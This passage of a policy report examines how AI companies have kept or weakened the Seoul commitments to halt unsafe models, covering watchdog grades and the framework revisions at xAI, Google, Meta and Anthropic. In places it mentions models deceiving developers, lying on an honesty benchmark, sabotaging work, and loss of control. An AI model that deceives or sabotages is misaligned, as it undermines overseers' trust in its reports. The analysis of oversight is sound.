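Companies should still share the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, but again only "as appropriate". The invented company might therefore announce that its residual risk is below its threshold without publishing the 90% figure or the tests behind it. A government might see those details, but researchers and journalists probably would not.

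This may conflict with a note on the word "thresholds", which ends, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The signatories did not specify whether outsiders or only the company should be able to make that assessment. Outsiders would need much of the evidence that paragraph VII allows a company to withhold. If only the company has to make the assessment, the note would mean only that thresholds should be clear enough for it to apply.

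### Why the promise still counts for something

Despite these gaps, the halting clause is unusually direct. It omits the terms "should" and "as appropriate", which qualify much of the text, and it is the only place in the eight numbered paragraphs where "commit" is a verb. It covers building a model as well as releasing it, and it has no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead. A signatory that admitted it could not bring a risk below its threshold, and then released the model anyway, would have broken an explicit public promise.

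*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the clause "a strong pre-commitment" which ensures that preventing an emergency comes before commercial pressure to deploy. "Ensures" is too strong, because commercial pressure can influence the estimate and the threshold before the clause applies. But once a company accepts that the conditions hold, the clause clearly puts prevention first.

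In the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the pledge "certainly more real than almost all other possible kinds of commitments". He also checked which companies were already complying with each paragraph, in what he described as quick comments from memory. For paragraph IV, he found relevant promises only from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and these differed greatly in strength. Anthropic would pause unless it had specified safeguards ready in time, OpenAI would pause as a last resort, and Google had promised only to make a plan.

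Stein-Perlman complained that few people read the policies, which would make such differences easy to miss. He wrote that where a company sets its thresholds and whether its mitigations are sufficient are "absolutely crucial", but hard to evaluate or to write commitments about, and that people might not notice if a company published a basically meaningless framework. He also regretted that the text had nothing on internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model, for instance to help develop the next one. A company that withheld a dangerous model from the public but gave it to its own engineers could claim that it had not deployed it.

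### Which kind of kill switch this is

The text contains one of the three things that "kill switch" could mean: a company's own rule to stop building or releasing a model. It does not require a device for shutting down a running system. A signatory could follow every paragraph and still publish weights that it can never recall, as long as it judged the risk would stay below its threshold.

Governments only advise, even when they disagree with a company. Suppose government evaluators tested the invented company's model and put the residual risk at 0.15%, while the company put it at 0.05%. The company should consider the evaluators' result "as appropriate", but it would use its own figure to decide whether to sell the model.

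## What outside assessors found

The easiest Seoul promise for outsiders to check was the one to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. In the text AGORA reproduces, publishing a framework was how companies would "demonstrate" that they had kept their other promises. A signatory that published nothing therefore broke one promise and made the rest very hard to check.

Several groups have since assessed the companies, but only the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded all sixteen original signatories on the Seoul promises. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of companies that have published a framework, so it covers only one of the promises. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks against a standard drawn from other dangerous industries. The Future of Life Institute's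 *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' general safety practices, and only one of its 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments.

### The Paris deadline

The Midas Project put its Seoul Commitment Tracker online as the deadline passed. Nine days later, it announced that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled all components of their promise. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the tracker's results as six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short.

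Even the six companies that had done everything got no more than a B-, because the tracker's grades also reflected quality. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. But it credited companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

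The tracker's author warned readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take" on the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Another assessor would have agreed on whether a company had published a framework by 10 February, because that is a question of fact. But deciding how far a vague threshold should lower a grade takes judgment, and a more lenient assessor could have given Anthropic a better grade for the same document.

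The author also questioned whether some of the published policies fulfilled the pledge at all. Meta had promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google had written that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other companies adopted similar ones. These doubts are reasonable, since the halting clause makes no exception for cost or competitors.

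### xAI's deadlines and its 50% limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025. It was eight pages long, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay on the Midas Project's findings, writes that the draft consisted largely of placeholders. xAI gave itself until 10 May to finish it and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported four days later. In July, with the framework still unfinished, the company released a new model, Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that Musk himself had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

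xAI's finished Risk Management Framework (2025) is dated 20 August, more than three months after the company's own deadline and more than six months after the one in the Seoul text. In the introduction, xAI promises "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" to manage risk, but the word "may" leaves the company free not to use them.

At least one threshold was precise. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks by itself than with one that only answers questions.

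xAI's argument is not absurd. A test of whether a chatbot lies to people may reveal little about a program that mostly writes code. But an exemption is much more convincing when a company writes it into its framework before it has a model that needs it. Otherwise it can find a reason why almost any threshold does not cover the product it is about to sell.

xAI's next model in Gallagher's account, Grok 4.1 Thinking, passed by a single point. She gives it an "honesty rate" of 49% and places it just below the threshold, so she presumably means that it lied 49% of the time. A result this close to the limit could be chance, or a sign that xAI had trained the model until it passed. The score alone cannot settle which.

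Of the cases in these assessments, the release of Grok Code Fast 1 comes closest to the situation the halting clause describes. xAI had set a numerical limit, found that the model exceeded it and released the model anyway. This is not a clear breach of the Seoul text, because the rate of lying on a test is only an indirect sign of a severe risk and xAI never accepted that its limit applied.

At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which it says complies with California's new transparency law. The Future of Life Institute still complained in July 2026 that "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions", and that this made xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". One of the institute's reviewers added that xAI had not defined who makes these decisions and had no advisory, audit or oversight body. This criticism is compatible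 with Gallagher's account, since a company can publish a limit of 50% without giving anyone the job of blocking a model that exceeds it.

The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and a newer version of xAI's framework took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). The criticism therefore applies to xAI's earlier publications and may not apply to its current policy.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

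An earlier version of METR's list had eleven frameworks, including xAI's draft, although the Midas Project had counted xAI among the companies that fell short. METR includes whatever a company has published as its framework and explicitly does not endorse the contents, so its total is a generous measure of compliance. By December 2025, METR had added Nvidia's framework, which brought the total to twelve.

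| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something related that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published no safety framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken their promise, including all three Chinese ones. That figure matches the last two rows of the table, so it includes IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on the user's own device. Counting both as failures is strict but fair, because the companies promised in the Seoul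 text a framework "focused on severe risks".

The eight companies might answer that they do not make frontier AI. That could explain why they have nothing to test, but it is a weaker excuse for not publishing a framework, because they promised one by a fixed date. METR has written a model policy for developers that have not reached the frontier. Naver, G42 and Cohere all published frameworks, though none of them is usually counted among the leaders.

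The publication rate also differed between the original signatories and the later ones. Ten of the original sixteen had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Of the four companies that joined the list in February 2025, the two American ones, Magic and Nvidia, had published and the two Chinese ones, 01.AI and MiniMax, had not.

More recent evidence covers only some of the twenty. The Future of Life Institute assessed seven signatories in its 2026 edition and found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It did not assess the other six companies in the lower rows of the table, so METR's December 2025 count remains the best guide to them. The count can also stay the same while policies change a lot. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026, the first of which dropped the company's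 pause commitment, but Anthropic counts as one publisher throughout.

All twelve frameworks on METR's list come from signatories, but other organisations have published them too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger protection and more oversight. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The Seoul text has recognisably the same structure. But the two organisations wrote the framework as an example for developers to adopt, so it does not commit any Chinese company to stop development or release.

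Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks but has not published the results, so a company with no public framework may be doing more than outsiders can see. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax had promised in Seoul to publish. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, so they have not broken a Seoul commitment by not publishing.

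### SaferAI's scores for the published frameworks

SaferAI rated several companies' risk management earlier in 2025, and none did better than "weak". Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and xAI scored 18%.

Stelling and colleagues published a much more detailed study that December, covering all twelve frameworks. They wrote 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company finds and measures risks, what it does about them and who is responsible. Applying every criterion to every framework required 780 judgments. For each one they published a score, the passage it rested on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company can see exactly where it disagrees.

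Anthropic again came first, with 34%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. These percentages measure how much of an ideal framework each company had committed to in writing, not how safe it is. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since older industries had decades to develop their practices.

The youth of the field explains only part of the low scores. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without having to invent anything. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks have long had such arrangements, and appointing a risk officer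 doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

Measuring risk is harder, and even the combined best practices scored only 39% on it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers, and a company can hardly apply the halting clause to a risk it has not thought of.

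Stelling and colleagues did not set out to test the Seoul promises, but two of their findings bear closely on them. Their ideal framework commits a company to pause development or deployment if it cannot achieve the safeguards it needs. Companies' actual frameworks were supposed to put the Seoul halting clause into practice, but most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, which often makes halting optional. Most also do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

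Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change. If this is right, those companies made revisions that the revision clause allows but did not give the public explanation it requires.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what staff do, and they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. A company could therefore gain points for promises it doesn't keep, or lose points for practices it follows but hasn't written down. The scoring was also partly subjective, although publishing the reasons for the scores makes them easier to dispute.

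### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute assesses developers more broadly than SaferAI does. Twice a year, it publishes an index in which a panel of academics and governance experts grades the leading developers from A to F. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, covered eight companies and 35 indicators. The panel used public documents and a survey that five of the eight companies answered, according to Fortune (2025).

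The July 2026 edition added Mistral and two indicators, one on the military use of AI and one on how companies respond to serious incidents. Seven reviewers graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, though not every reviewer graded every area. The Future of Life Institute then averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results, with the underlying scores in brackets, and the grades for safety frameworks.

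| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Frameworks, December 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
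| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not assessed | F (0.33) | Not assessed | F |

Small changes in the letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, to just below the boundary of 2.3, and in one passage the Institute still calls the new grade a C+. By contrast, xAI's score nearly halved, and for the first time since the index began, the company did not answer the survey.

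The grades for frameworks are also a poor guide to whether a company has kept a promise to stop. Alibaba rose from F to D- without publishing a framework, partly because reviewers gave it credit for its dedicated safety teams. Anthropic rose from C+ to B- in the same seven months in which it withdrew its pause commitment. The reviewers disliked the withdrawal but gave more weight to the new framework's detail and its provisions for outside review.

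In their written comments, the reviewers were far more critical. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain red lines. One reviewer complained that developers no longer required themselves to apply their rules strictly when competitors did not, and the Institute warned that this encourages a race to the bottom. Axios covered the retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

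This finding concerns the companies' own frameworks, and a company can weaken its framework without breaking the Seoul text. If it tests less often, for example, the halting clause still applies whenever a test reveals an unmanageable risk. A condition that lets a company go ahead when its competitors do is harder to reconcile with that clause. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates the evidence, because a company that reserves the right to follow its competitors has not announced that it will release a model it knows to be unsafe.

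The reviewers also looked at who inside each company could order a stop. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, they could not find anyone with clear authority to block a launch against the wishes of senior management. OpenAI's leadership can override the group that advises it on safety. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives the board no power over decisions to deploy.

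They also found gaps in the evidence that such a person would need. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In these trials, researchers compare how well two groups carry out a dangerous task, one with access to the model and one without. This is one of the most direct ways to learn whether a model would help a would-be attacker. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that the testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use", which is too late to prevent the internal use of a dangerous model.

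The Institute, like SaferAI, relied mainly on what companies had chosen to publish. It could not verify their claims, so it had to assume that official reports were true. Unlike SaferAI, it set no fixed weights and kept the seven reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed or why a company received a C rather than a D.

The judges' own views also matter. The Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said alongside the July results that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". David Krueger, one of the reviewers, initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs a youth organisation that campaigns for regulation. A panel that thought catastrophe unlikely would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, where all nine companies did worst, or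 might have left it out. But the judges' outlook doesn't affect whether a company has published a framework, and anyone can read the wording of a pause pledge.

The index's only indicator about Seoul tracks whether a company signed, whether it published a framework and how far it has implemented that framework. The index rated Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still in the process. Anthropic's rating is based on its own survey answer, so it is closer to a self-report than to an outside finding, and it does not show that Anthropic would stop if it had to.

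Mistral and Z.ai had signed but published nothing. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, Stelling and colleagues explain, requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may therefore have an unpublished framework that regulators can read, so an F for having no published framework does not prove that the company has no policy. It would still have missed the Seoul deadline, because it had promised to publish its framework.

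## Google and Meta: a late safety report and a revised promise to stop

Google met the Seoul deadline. It published the second version of its safety framework on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened. Seven weeks later it released its most capable model without a safety report, and British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

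Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025, claiming that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". TIME reported that within days the company had rolled it out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, explaining on X that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap". Google had not yet published a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model.

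On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into full production. Six days later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics thought Google had violated promises made to the US government and at an international summit. According to the chronology in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google did not answer the magazine's direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) had tested the model.

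The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long according to Fortune and eight according to TIME, with a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw a race to the bottom. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document also mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Google published further technical reports up to June, and PauseAI found no testers named in those either.

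If Google's results were right, the model was below the company's thresholds and the halting clause did not apply. But the case does test the promises that the clause depends on. A company has to assess a model before release, and outsiders need some way of knowing that it did. For 34 days, they had little more than Doshi's word that Google had assessed this one.

### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

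PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, came out on 29 August. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, and its volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The press reported 60 signatories, and the campaign's page now lists 63. They are members of the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

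The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They relied mainly on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, under which companies explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing their models. They also quoted the promises to assess risks before deploying a model (paragraph I) and to provide public transparency (paragraph VII). They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which outsiders tested each model and when.

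Google denied any breach. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*) that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the British institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. The company told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the British institute the model only after its release on 25 March.

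Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group chose Google for the letter because DeepMind is headquartered in London, and that other apparent violations worried it too. The letter is therefore not evidence that Google behaved worse than its rivals. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025.

The British government avoided saying whether Google had complied when a member of parliament asked in July for its assessment. In the written reply, *Google* (Clark, 2025), the minister Feryal Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its institute was in discussions with all major developers. She then welcomed Google's newest framework.

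### Did Google break the pledge?

The Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models, so Google did not miss one. Fortune and TIME wrote that signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. In AGORA's copy, that phrase is in the opening passage's list of good practices and covers a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Paragraph VII covers transparency about risk assessment. It also sets no date, and it contains the exceptions for information that is risky to disclose or commercially sensitive.

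The label "experimental" matters more, because paragraph I requires an assessment before a company deploys a model and the text never defines "deploy". Doshi described experimental releases as a limited way to collect feedback before launch. That description would fit a trial with a few hundred invited testers, but not a product open to hundreds of millions of people. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared the practice to a carmaker asking the public to report when the brakes don't work.

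Google's later documents support the signatories on this point. The framework in force that spring required internal approval before a "general availability" release of a model that had reached a danger threshold, so such a model could be released publicly at an earlier stage without that approval. The next version, published 24 days after the letter, referred to "external deployments" instead, and the April 2026 version defines these as releases to anyone outside Google. Under that definition, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. There is no sign that the letter prompted the change.

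Still, this shows only that Google had to assess the model before 25 March, and Google says it did. PauseAI alleges a violation of the "spirit" of paragraph I, conceding that the wording does not support its case. Companies should consider outside results "as appropriate", so Google was also free to send the model to the British institute late. Because it did, the institute could not have found a reason to delay the release.

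The charge under paragraph VIII is much stronger. That paragraph isn't qualified by "as appropriate", and the commercial exception in paragraph VII covers only paragraphs I to VI. A company therefore has to say how outsiders are involved, even if the answer is that none are. Google's first card did not mention outsiders, its second mentioned them without naming them, and the company waited until August, five months after the release, to say whether a government had tested the model. Google could reply that paragraph VIII concerns its models in general, and that its framework already said it might use external evaluators. But saying that it might use them does not explain how they are involved. On a fair reading, Google fell short of paragraph VIII until it answered TIME, and then largely made up for it.

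The letter is less reliable on the sequence of events. Its signatories wrote that only a minimal card appeared "a month later". The card appeared after 22 days, and they did not mention the 17-page document, which had been public for four months when they published the letter.

Companies can also get around the commitments by choosing how to label their models. In 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", and the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models. This argument is better than Google's because "frontier model" at least has a definition, but in both cases the company chose the label that determined whether the public got a report.

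Even a report published on time would have come too late to address the risks of a company's internal use of a model. Only a rule on development or internal use can address those risks, and Google's framework has changed most in this area.

### From "would" to "may" to nothing

Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its framework Critical Capability Levels. The company runs "early warning" tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, and then draws up a response plan.

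Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) also said that if the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. So Google never promised simply to stop. It could test more carefully instead, as long as no model reached a critical level without adequate security or went into use without adequate safeguards.

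Google promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if it could not apply adequate mitigations. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), released nine months later, the response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold until the company can apply such mitigations. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) omit the sentence about a hold. Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July 2026.

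| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Condition for release | Condition for further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "Would" pause, or add other protocols | Appropriate safeguards against misuse | Appropriate security before a critical level |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Plan "may involve" a pause | Internal approval of a safety case before general availability | No fixed condition |
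| 3.0, September 2025 | No provision for a pause | Internal approval of a safety case before external deployment | Adequate security for the model's weights |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No provision for a pause | Internal finding that the residual risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels | Adequate security for the model's weights |

A safety case is a structured argument that safeguards have reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Its approval is a real condition on release, and now applies before any external deployment, not only before general availability. But Version 3.1 lets Google skip the full assessment for small releases to trusted testers if the responsible body accepts the remaining risk.

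The two latest versions state that safeguards against misuse are "required only for external deployment". A model that could help someone build a weapon may therefore stay in training without them, provided that its weights are secure enough. Google can meet this security condition by reaching the level it recommends, matching the security of comparable models elsewhere, or judging that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Version 3.0 offered these options only as examples. Version 3.1 tightened the condition slightly by dropping the words "for example".

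The Seoul promise covers development as well as deployment, but Google's framework no longer contains a step at which development stops because mitigation has failed. There is a case for continuing development, since a model on a secure server can't help a terrorist and engineers often need to keep training a model to make it safer.

The Future of Life Institute had this kind of change in mind when it advised Google DeepMind in July 2026 to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". It did not identify the sentence, but the clearest candidate in the documents is the one that changed from "would" to "may" and was then dropped. The Institute also praised the same framework for extending to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and internal use. Another assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also describes the update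 as an improvement overall, but with a thin new governance section and limited external accountability.

That section is one paragraph long and does not name anyone who could block a release. Version 2.0 listed three bodies that might approve a response plan, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but the later versions refer only to "the appropriate governance function".

Google also changed how it measures the risk of a release. Since version 3.0, it may consider what other companies' public models can do. If a rival's model is just as capable and poorly protected, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because an attacker who already has one such tool gains little from a second, but it works badly as a rule for an industry. Each company can cite the others' models to justify its own release, so the least careful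 company lowers the standard for all. And if the rival later withdraws its model, Google's becomes the attacker's only source. The Seoul text contains no such allowance for competitors' models.

None of this withdrew the Seoul pledge, which Google reaffirmed in August 2025. But the revision clause required the company to explain the change publicly. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced version 3.0 as the company's "most comprehensive approach yet". The version history in the 2026 document lists six changes for version 3.1 and none for 3.0, so it does not explain why the hold disappeared.

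### Meta's stop provision and the delayed Muse model

Meta started with a more definite promise than Google. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level. A model was critical if it uniquely enabled one of the catastrophes Meta had listed, which involved cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the setting where it planned to release the model. At the next level down, "high", Meta would hold back the release but could continue development.

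This is close to the halting clause, with two qualifications. First, the word "uniquely" makes the test depend on competitors again, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack if another available tool would also enable it. Second, the judgment is tied to a planned release, so Meta can avoid a stop by changing the plan. A model too dangerous to publish as open weights might be acceptable on Meta's own servers, where the company can filter requests and close accounts.

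Meta has since updated the framework. The Future of Life Institute credited it with adding detail on how the company identifies and models threats, and provisions on losing control of a model, though its reviewers judged efforts of this kind across the industry "entirely inadequate". The Institute also listed Meta among the companies retreating from their pause pledges, but did not cite a passage. It advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore what they had withdrawn, while its advice to Meta covered measurable thresholds, audits and whistleblower protection. The evidence that Meta softened its promise is therefore weaker than the evidence about Google, whose successive versions anyone can compare line by line.

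ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security as an example of restraint, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The delay shows that Meta will sometimes accept a commercial cost. But the stated reason doesn't show whether the model had reached the "high" level or had an ordinary flaw that Meta wanted to fix before launch. Only in the first case would Meta have been applying its framework. In either case, delaying a launch is a weaker step than ending development, which Meta had promised to do at the "critical" level.

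Google made a similar choice at the end of that month, when it gave its new model Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Koray Kavukçuoğlu, the company's chief AI architect, on the need for "a phased approach" to capabilities "at this level". He did not say in that passage whether "this level" meant one of the critical levels in Google's framework.

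## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Google dropped its provision for a pause without explanation. Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety framework, withdrew its pause commitment on 24 February 2026 and published its reasons the same day. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which relays a report in TIME.

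### The promise and its exception

The Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 tied Anthropic's promise to pause to its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company defined the lower levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. In May 2025 it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, including programs called classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards.

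The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic made much broader in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a commentary on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own models would then add little risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

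When Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, its policy contained only the emergency exception. Five months later it widened the exception to take account of competitors, which the halting clause in the commitments does not allow for. Its policy therefore conflicted with the clause more than a year before it withdrew the pause commitment.

Many outsiders still took the promise as binding, and some of Anthropic's staff encouraged them to. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

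### What Anthropic still promises on its own

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic used to present some of these industry-wide recommendations as its own commitments, but now says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
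|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons of this kind, far deadlier than past ones | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
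| Sabotage work that people rely on it for | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and how the company monitors it | A strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test the model's behaviour | A strong argument that states, company insiders and the model itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

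The change affects future safeguards. Anthropic did not weaken any already in place, as Williams and Freund point out. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors lagged behind. Now it starts at a lower level and will go higher only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The biggest loss is security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic now recommends but no longer commits to.

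Two new kinds of document partly replace the pause commitment. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but the company has committed to grade its own progress and to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching its unconventional security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards.

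The other new document, the Risk Report, appears every three to six months and covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic uses it to estimate the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make that judgment. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the danger anyway, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision.

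Covering internal models fills a gap in the Seoul text. But Anthropic must submit a report to outside reviewers only if the report both covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up top-level research and omits important information from its public version. Williams and Freund write that the company will otherwise be "grading its own homework".

### When Anthropic would still delay

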